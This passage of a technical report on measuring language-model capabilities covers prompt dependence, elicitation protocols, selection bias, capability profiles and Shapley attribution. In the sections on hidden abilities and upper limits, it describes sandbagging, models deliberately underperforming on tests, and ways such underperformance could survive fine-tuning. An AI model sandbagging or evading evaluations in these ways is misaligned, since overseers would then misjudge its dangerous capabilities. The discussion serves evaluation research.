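| How to convert minutes to hours and calculate a speed | 72 | 120 |
| "The time is 2.5 hours" | 72 | 60 |
| "The answer is 60 km/h" | 60 | 60 |

Under the conditional account, the model has the ability in the first case, however long the hint is, because the same page works for every problem. In the second case, the model can divide a distance by a time, but someone else has converted the minutes, and in the third it only copies.

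This test works only if the hint stays fixed. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any procedure that turns a question into an input, so their definition allows a helper to solve each problem and write the answer into a new hint. The model would then give the right answer after every change, even though the helper had solved the problems. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that repeats the prompt isn't trying to do the task. They are right, but an experimenter has to pair a question with a hint that gives the wrong answer to detect the copying.

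*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, makes both comparisons. It measures a model's performance on a task with no help, with correct answers to the preceding steps, and with false answers to those steps. If the model in the car example scores 10% with no help and 90% when the prompt supplies the converted time, it can usually do the division, and the conversion is the main problem. If false conversions push its score below 10%, it is using the answers in the prompt instead of its own.

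Under another definition, a model that needs a special hint does not have the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and persists despite minor changes of wording. A model that scores 0.9 with one prompt and 0.1 with 19 others averages only 0.14. On the conditional account, it still has the ability, provided that its successes are real attempts. The average better predicts what ordinary users will get from the model, but the score with the best prompt is a better guide to what a determined user could get.

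### How to search for a better prompt

Elicitation is the search for that best performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several methods besides rewording the prompt: breaking a task into steps, giving the model tools, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticize one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance by the same amount as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

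METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own, separates the questions used for the search from those used for the result. METR (2024) calls them the development set and the test set. Applied to prompts, the procedure is:

1. Choose a baseline prompt, a scoring rule and a token budget, and run a small pilot.
2. Divide the questions into a development set and a test set, and check that no test question has a near-copy in the development set.
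3. Write variants of the prompt that differ in their instructions, solved examples, tools or reasoning steps.
4. Run the variants on the development set, read the failures, and revise.
5. Pick the variant with the best development score.
6. Run that variant and the baseline on the test set, and report both scores along with the number of variants tried.

Interpreting the failures in step 4 takes judgement. The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish spurious failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limitation, from failures with no obvious fix. Evaluators should fix the spurious ones even when they first appear on the test set, for example by correcting a broken tool and running the task again. For the others, they should reduce them as far as they can on the development set and accept those that remain. Some failures fall between the two types, because the fix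 helps in one context but may cause problems on other tasks.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* notes that this rule leads evaluators to overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. An evaluator who repairs every failure by telling the model what to do next eventually gives it the whole long hint.

The search has no natural stopping point. METR considers a search thorough enough if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score on the test tasks. This standard is sensible, but it depends on the methods other teams know. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well, which helps later teams avoid repeating failed attempts.

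### Why the best score is too high

The separate test set in METR's procedure corrects a selection error. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.60, and the experimenter tests each on its own 100 questions. Each observed score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049. The highest of 20 independent, roughly normal results lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

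0.60 + 1.87 × 0.049 = 0.69

The winning prompt is no better than the others, and its expected accuracy on new questions is 0.60. The error grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions.

| Prompts tried | Expected best score, 100 questions each | Expected best score, 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

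Running all the prompts on the same questions reduces the error, because an easy set raises every score together. If the chance errors in any two prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score among 20 prompts falls from 0.69 to about 0.66. But the whole set may still be unusually easy or hard, so the development score remains a poor estimate.

A search can find a real improvement and still exaggerate its size. If one of the 20 prompts has a true accuracy of 0.70 and the rest 0.60, the better prompt will have the best score on its 100 questions a little under 60% of the time. Over many such searches, the selected prompt would average about 0.66 on new questions, up from 0.60. The test set measures only the selected prompt, and a better one may have scored lower in the search by chance. If the team revises its prompt after seeing the test score, the test set becomes another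 development set and the exaggeration returns.

Selection also affects comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that each model should have the prompt that suits it best, because the same prompt may lower one model's performance more than another's. HELM, a large evaluation project by Liang and colleagues (2022), instead gave every model the same prompts. Individual prompts are fairer to a model that needs an unusual prompt, but only if the search is equally thorough for every model. Two equally good models would appear to differ by 0.06 if one had the best of 5 prompts and the other the best of 100, each tested on 100 questions. Scoring the chosen prompts on a separate test set removes that false difference, but not the real advantage of a longer search.

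*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register their plan in advance and explain any departures from it, to make hidden prompt searches easier to detect. Readers could then see how many prompts the evaluators tried before the one they reported.

### Testing the search on models with a hidden ability

Normally nobody knows how much ability a search has missed. To create cases where the answer is known, some researchers have trained a model to do badly at a task it can do. They then apply an elicitation method and measure how much of the ability it recovers.

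Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared three methods for unlocking hidden abilities in two kinds of model, one of them designed to be harder to unlock. The methods were prompting; activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs; and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the more resistant kind. Combining methods helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it. The coding result is direct evidence that a serious search through prompts can miss an ability the model has.

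Fine-tuning may teach the model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. Harding and Sharadin treat success after brief fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, provided the fine-tuning used very little compute compared with the original training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), an earlier study, supports this reading for hidden abilities. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the ability, even when they came from a restricted subject area, and such demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the model how to do the task in other areas. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of demonstrating them, also often worked but was somewhat less reliable.

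A useful control would be to use the same examples to train a similar model that never had the ability. If that model improved just as much, the training alone could explain the result.

### When can elicitation set an upper limit?

A successful search shows that a model can score at least as well as the result, but safety decisions often need assurance that it can't do better. The main concern in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is that a model may deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning supports an upper limit only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks, the training penalizes this behaviour, and the penalty removes it.

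Each condition can fail. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training never penalises the underperformance. The penalty can also fail to discourage underperformance when people can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best, or when the model works best in a way no human would demonstrate. Agents in RE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training an agent to imitate people might make it worse. A model trained by reinforcement learning could also avoid trying the strategies that would earn a reward, so the training would never strengthen them.

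The experiments with hidden abilities don't fully answer these concerns. Redwood Research points out that developers built all of those models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently to training. The experiments also can only recover performance that someone has already observed, so they can't test for abilities that nobody has managed to elicit. Redwood Research still expects a variety of successful tests to be strong evidence, because "do not underperform" is simple to learn, which is a general reason for fine-tuning to work.

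The pattern of failures also provides some evidence. METR checks that success rates approach 100% as tasks get easier and has someone read the failed runs. A model that solves hard problems but fails similar easy ones probably has an elicitation problem or is underperforming on purpose. When a score's 95% confidence interval includes the level at which precautions begin, METR advises evaluators to run more trials or treat the model as if it had reached that level. The interval covers only chance variation with the methods the evaluators tried, so an upper limit on the model's ability also needs a safety margin in case better methods raise the score.

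An upper limit on a model's ability can be a more modest claim if it covers only what particular users could get the model to do. Redwood Research compares the testers with the users they stand in for. A hundred full-time testers may well outdo a lone attacker, but not the combined efforts of everyone who might work on a publicly released model over the following years.

### How often do papers describe their elicitation?

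Readers can't judge a low score without knowing how the experimenters obtained it, and most academic papers leave out basic details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation.

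An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. An abstract can therefore report that AI can't do a task when the study tested only one small model, with reasoning turned off and no tools.

The audit also found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance. This figure is less certain, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the evaluation dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Neither gap shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations with newer models or better prompts.

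### What attribution adds to a search

Shapley values can show why a search for a better prompt succeeded. Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy on the test set from 0.30 to 0.70 by adding a format instruction, a solved example and a calculator. If the format instruction has a Shapley value of 0.25, out of the total gain of 0.40, the original score was low mainly because the model presented its answers badly, and it was poor evidence about the model's mathematical ability. If the calculator has that value instead, the claim that the model can do the task should be about the model with a calculator.

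The scores should come from questions that were not used to choose the prompt. If selection error makes the complete prompt's score 0.09 too high and leaves the other scores unchanged, the Shapley value of each of the three components will be 0.03 too high, because the values must add up to the total gain.

Shapley values divide the gain among only the components that the experimenter included. They add up correctly whether or not a much better prompt exists, so they can't show that the search missed one. A component with a value of zero may also still be useful. In the earlier example of two hints that work only together, the formula gets a Shapley value of zero if the experimenter never includes its constant as a component.

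## How do these measurements enter a description of what a model can do?

The most limited description of a model is a score with the conditions that produced it: the model version, the full prompt, the harness, the token limit, the answer extractor and the questions. It means only that the same set-up would give about the same score again.

A dependence profile supplements a model's score by listing the prompt components that raise or lower it, with an interval for each effect. These effects differ between models. Liu's tool-use instructions, for example, had a Shapley value of 0.177 for the 8B model and 0.302 for the 70B model. The profile helps an engineer decide which components to keep, but only for questions like the ones in the test.

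A capability profile has a more ambitious purpose, which is to predict success on new tasks. It consists of estimated ability levels that a user can compare with what a new task requires. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a high jumper. An athlete who has cleared 85% of attempts may have faced low bars, so the percentage is a poor guide to the next jump. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres but no more, we can predict failure at three.

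### Rating tasks and models on one scale

For a language model, the height of the bar becomes the task demand, which is how much of a given ability a question requires. If *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the demand, the simplest formula for success is the logistic function:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

The log-odds of success are then *a* − *d*. A model with ability 3 succeeds on 88% of questions at demand 1, 50% at demand 3 and 12% at demand 5.

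Psychologists use the same kind of formula in item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from many test-takers' results. Those estimates shift when the test-takers change, and the group of AI models changes every month. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by rating questions against written rubrics before any model answers them.

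They use 18 scales, each with levels described from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. In an example from the 2025 preprint, a classic puzzle about a girl who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The other two scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions, marked as a single question, need no more mathematical ability than one. But a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only 60% of the time. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice options can make a question easier without changing the knowledge it tests.

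GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the demand level. At each level, they leave out questions with a higher demand on any other scale. They fit a logistic curve to the remaining results and take the area under it as the ability. For a curve like the one above with a midpoint of 3, the area is 3.05, so the ability is close to the demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

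The selection doesn't fully separate the abilities. A question at level 4 for logical reasoning may also be at level 4 for scientific knowledge, and a model that lacks the knowledge will then appear to reason badly.

The ratings can explain scores that seem contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its estimated abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark, and 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, even though GPQA has lower reasoning demands. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low GPQA score to the benchmark's high demands for scientific knowledge.

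### Do the ratings predict success?

A profile could explain known scores and still be wrong, so predicting new results is the more important test. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict success on a question from the question's ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a LLaMA language model with extra training for the task.

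The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. On test questions from the same tasks as the training questions, the ratings scored 0.84, about the same as LLaMA. On tasks left out of the training, they scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.74 for the word summary. On entire benchmarks left out of the training, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two methods fell by more.

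The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. This may matter more than the small lead over LLaMA in AUROC to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

These tests support the demand ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles. The random forests learned the relation between ratings and success separately for each model, without using the model's 18 estimated abilities. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues say that combining the abilities with the demands could predict success, but they trained separate predictors instead. A user who has only the published profile therefore shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

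The battery also contains very few good questions at level 5 or above on the scales, so estimates beyond 5 depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Newer models have long since overtaken OpenAI's o1, one of the models tested, and profiling them would need harder questions.

### Adding bias and noise

A model can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) includes such reasons in a "measurement layout", a set of equations that predicts an agent's chance of success from the features of a task and the agent's abilities, biases and noise. Fitting the equations to the agent's results gives a range of plausible values for each quantity.

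Their first example uses a competition in which software agents had to find a reward in a simulated arena. The layout has four unknowns for each agent: navigation ability *N*, visual ability *V*, a bias *b* towards the right and a noise level *n*. Writing σ for the logistic function, the equations are:

navigation = σ(*N* − distance × (1 + *r*/2) + *b* × side)

vision = σ(*V* − smallness)

success = (1 − *n*) × navigation × vision + *n* × *c*

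Here *r* is 1 if the reward is behind the agent, 0 if it is in front and 0.5 if it is to one side. Side is 1 for a reward on the right, −1 for one on the left and 0 for one in the centre. Smallness is higher for smaller rewards, and *c* is a constant fixed in advance. The formula multiplies navigation by vision because neither is useful without the other.

Suppose *N* = 3, *V* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5, *n* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5. The reward has a smallness of 0.5 and is on the right, at a distance that counts as 2 after adjusting for direction. The navigation term is σ(1.5) = 0.82, the vision term is σ(1) = 0.73, and the chance of success is 0.58. If the reward were on the left, the navigation term would be σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the chance of success would be 0.46, so averaging over both sides would hide the bias.

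Burden and colleagues fitted this layout to 68 agents, with 69 tasks each. They repeatedly held out a fifth of the tasks and used the layout to predict the results. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, these predictions were better than those based on the agent's average success rate.

The individual estimates are much less certain. Two agents, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar success rates (30% and 28%), although Thursday's estimated navigation ability was higher. Burden and colleagues attribute the similarity to Thursday's stronger bias to the right. But the estimated biases were 1.14 and 0.19, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.79, so the data are also compatible with no difference in bias.

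A more demanding test used simulated agents whose true abilities were known. One team created 30 agents for tasks about object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. A second team, which did not know how the first had built the agents, inferred their profiles from the results and described about 75% of them correctly.

The layout's failures show how much its results depend on its equations. It did not identify agents that imitated object permanence by going to where they had last seen the reward. It also gave the wrong result for an agent that understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The equations had no term for the type of task, so more data of the same kind would not fix this error.

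### Nineteen thousand questions and six models

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied both ideas to language models and a range of jobs, from warehouse work to programming. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate questions from 22 benchmarks on 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings did not agree. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others too. The final battery had 19,535 questions.

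Questions usually draw on several abilities, so predicting success requires a rule for combining them. Suppose a system's ability exceeds a question's demand by 3 in language but falls short by 1 in planning. If strengths compensate for weaknesses, the average margin is 1 and the chance of success is σ(1) = 0.73. If only the weakest ability matters, the chance is σ(−1) = 0.27. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise that gives more weight to the weakest ability, which yields 0.42 here. Their formula also includes an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers the log-odds of success on every question.

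In a test on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, the estimates recovered the shape of each profile, meaning its relative strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. For the overall level, the correlation was only 0.12 when each system had its own intercept, but 0.98 when all the systems shared one.

Raising every ability by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a single system's results can't determine its overall level of ability. Sharing one intercept across systems solves this by assuming that nothing besides ability raises or lowers one system's success on every question. The prompt can break that assumption. If an extractor misses many of one model's correct answers because of their format, that model's estimated abilities will be lower.

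The simulation is also an easy test because the same equations generated the results and recovered the abilities. It shows that the calculation works if the equations are right. Prunty and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether real tasks combine abilities in this way.

They then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average ability, and its largest advantage was in planning. All six seemed strong in factual knowledge, with an average of 5.6, and weak in object permanence, with an average of 0.3. These averages are not directly comparable, because the rubrics don't make level 4 on one scale equivalent to level 4 on another. No question in the battery reached level 5 on any dimension, so the 5.6 for knowledge is also higher than any level the study tested.

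To connect the profiles with work, 410 employees rated which abilities mattered most for their activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score for all 18 activities. But an ability can be important to a job even if the job doesn't require much of it. For example, reading short delivery notes depends on language ability but requires only a little. The scores therefore compare models but do not give the probability that a model will do the work correctly.

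A deeper objection to all such ratings is that the rubrics describe what a task demands of a person, and a model may do the task another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning but models often succeed by matching patterns. The predictive tests of Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection, because ratings unrelated to how models succeed would not have predicted their success on new tasks.

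### A hint has no fixed value

A dependence profile is not yet a capability profile, because the effect of a component depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose a hint lowers the demand of every question by 1. The logistic formula gives these gains for two models, one with ability 3 and one with ability 6:

| Demand without the hint | Ability 3, without hint | Ability 3, with hint | Gain, ability 3 | Gain, ability 6 |
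|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.072 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.231 |

The hint does the same thing in every row, but its value for the weaker model ranges from 0.029 to 0.231. That value would be 0.190 on a test with equal numbers of questions at demands 2 and 4, and 0.090 on a test with equal numbers at demands 2 and 7. The weaker model seems to depend on the hint far more than the stronger one on the first test, but the stronger model gains more on the second.

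Interactions can also come from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose the prompt can include two such hints, each lowering the demand by 1 whether or not the other is present. For the model with ability 3, their Harsanyi dividend is −0.078 at demand 2, zero at demand 4 and +0.042 at demand 7. The hints look redundant on easy questions and complementary on hard ones, but only because the logistic curve flattens at both ends.

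Measuring success on each question in log-odds would remove both effects, since each hint always adds 1. This works only if the formula is right and the experimenter can estimate the probability of success on each question. If the score is accuracy, the profile needs to include the effect at each demand level, not just the average.

### Lower demand, bias or fewer lost answers

A measurement layout can include prompt components, and different components belong in different parts of it. A hint that supplies a formula lowers the demand for knowledge. Tools can lower the demand for other abilities. Prunty and colleagues note, for example, that software that tracks an agent's surroundings effectively gives the agent object permanence.

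A phrase that pushes the model towards answer A acts as a bias, like the agents' preference for the right. It helps when A is correct and hurts otherwise. An instruction about answer format may reduce the share of correct answers that the extractor misses without changing the model's reasoning, which makes it part of the noise.

The next table shows how much each kind of component changes the accuracy of a model with ability 3. The push adds 1 to the log-odds of answer A in a two-option question. The extractor misses a fifth of the correct answers without the format instruction and none with it.

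| Component | Demand 2 | Demand 4 | Demand 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint that lowers demand by 1 | +0.150 | +0.231 | +0.029 |
| Push towards A, when A is correct | +0.150 | +0.231 | +0.029 |
| Push towards A, when A is wrong | −0.231 | −0.150 | −0.011 |
| Format instruction | +0.146 | +0.054 | +0.004 |

(The formula ignores lucky guesses, which would raise the success rates on hard two-option questions.)

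On questions at demand 2, the hint and the format instruction have almost the same effect, so a benchmark of easy questions can't distinguish them. At demand 4, the hint's effect is about four times as large. The push looks exactly like the hint if A is always correct, but changing which option is correct reveals the difference. To identify a component's role, an experimenter therefore has to measure its effect at several demand levels and with the correct answer in different positions.

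The distinction matters when someone uses the profile to predict success on a new task. A format instruction will probably help on any task that uses the same extractor. A formula will help only if the task needs it, and a push towards answer A will help only if A happens to be correct.

### Explaining a model that predicts success

Shapley values can also explain a surrogate, a second model trained to predict a language model's success from features of the task and the prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained random forests as surrogates, using the demand ratings as features. An experimenter could add prompt features, such as the number of solved examples, and calculate how much each feature contributes to a predicted success rate.

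The result measures what the surrogate relies on. To compute the Shapley value of a prompt component, by contrast, the experimenter adds and removes the component and runs the language model each time. A surrogate can use existing results, so it takes much less computation, but any accidental pattern in those results can affect the credit.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 15 open models and 523 prompt configurations to grade 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, and asked which features of the prompts and models mattered most. On 91 of the 103 grading criteria, a model with the best configuration for that criterion could replace one human grader without reducing agreement among the graders. Choosing the best of so many configurations somewhat inflates this result.

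In this experiment, a software setting forced every model except the GPT-OSS models to answer in JSON. Suppose the GPT-OSS models' rate of agreement with the human graders was 0.10 higher than the other models'. A surrogate could attribute the whole difference to the model family, all of it to the missing JSON setting, or 0.05 to each. All three versions make identical predictions, so we can't determine from the data which is right.

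Filling in absent features according to how they occur together gives each of the two features a Shapley value of 0.05, even if the surrogate uses only one of them, so these values can't show which feature affects performance. Running GPT-OSS with the JSON setting would show this, because the two features would no longer always change together.

Weaker correlations cause a milder form of the same problem. In Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings, the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with both critical thinking and logical reasoning. A surrogate may predict success well from these three scales but divide the credit among them almost arbitrarily.

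### Swapping the model behind each module

CapaBench, the benchmark from *Who's the MVP?*, uses Shapley values to compare language models in different roles within an agent. It replaces a default model with the tested model in one or more modules. ShapleyFlow (2026) uses the same kind of swap to choose a model for each module.

CapaBench runs all 16 combinations of its four modules, so the presence of the tested model in one module is uncorrelated with its presence in another, and the problem with the JSON setting doesn't arise. The values still depend on the default model. Suppose an agent has two modules and succeeds only if both succeed, and the tested model succeeds 90% of the time in either role. If the default model succeeds 50% of the time, replacing it with the tested model in both modules raises the agent's success rate from 0.25 to 0.81, so each module has a value of 0.28. If the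 default succeeds 80% of the time, the rate rises from 0.64 to 0.81, and each value is 0.085.

A high Shapley value for planning therefore isn't an ability level that someone could compare with the demands of a new task. The 16 scores are more useful than the Shapley values for choosing the models in an existing agent, because the best combination is the one with the highest score, as long as the result holds on a fresh set of tasks.

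### A specimen entry

A short description can combine all of this, as in the entry below for an invented model and an invented set of 400 physics problems.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Model version and date; full prompt on file; calculator; limit of 4,000 tokens; answers marked by a stated program; prompt chosen from 12 on separate problems |
| Score | Accuracy 0.62 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.67) |
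| Wording | 0.58 to 0.65 across ten equivalent wordings |
| Reference prompt | 0.38, with the question and the answer format only |
| Dependence (Shapley values) | Formula sheet +0.15 (0.10 to 0.20); solved example +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09); calculator +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Dependence by demand | Formula sheet +0.08 at levels 1 and 2, +0.22 at levels 3 and 4 |
| Demands tested | Quantitative reasoning, levels 1 to 4; knowledge of physics, levels 1 to 3 |
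| Ability | Quantitative reasoning 3.1 (2.8 to 3.4), with the complete prompt |
| Prediction | AUROC 0.77 and average calibration gap 0.05 on 200 problems from another source |
| Not tested | Problems with diagrams; reasoning above level 4; languages other than English |

The three Shapley values add up to the gain of 0.24 over the reference prompt. The line for dependence by demand suggests that the formula sheet will probably matter more for users with harder problems than its average indicates. The ability is reported together with a prompt because the formula sheet and the calculator contribute to the performance. The score of 0.62 is a lower bound on what a better prompt might achieve.

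The prediction line gives readers a reason to trust the ability estimate beyond the 400 problems. Without it, the entry would still be a useful dependence profile, but the figure of 3.1 would only summarize results already in the other lines.

The parts of the entry also go out of date at different times. A new harness requires new runs to measure the score, the dependence and the ability, but the demand ratings stay valid because they describe the problems. Evaluators can also reuse the ratings for a new model, but they need to measure the effect of the formula sheet again, since it may be smaller for a model that already knows the formulas.
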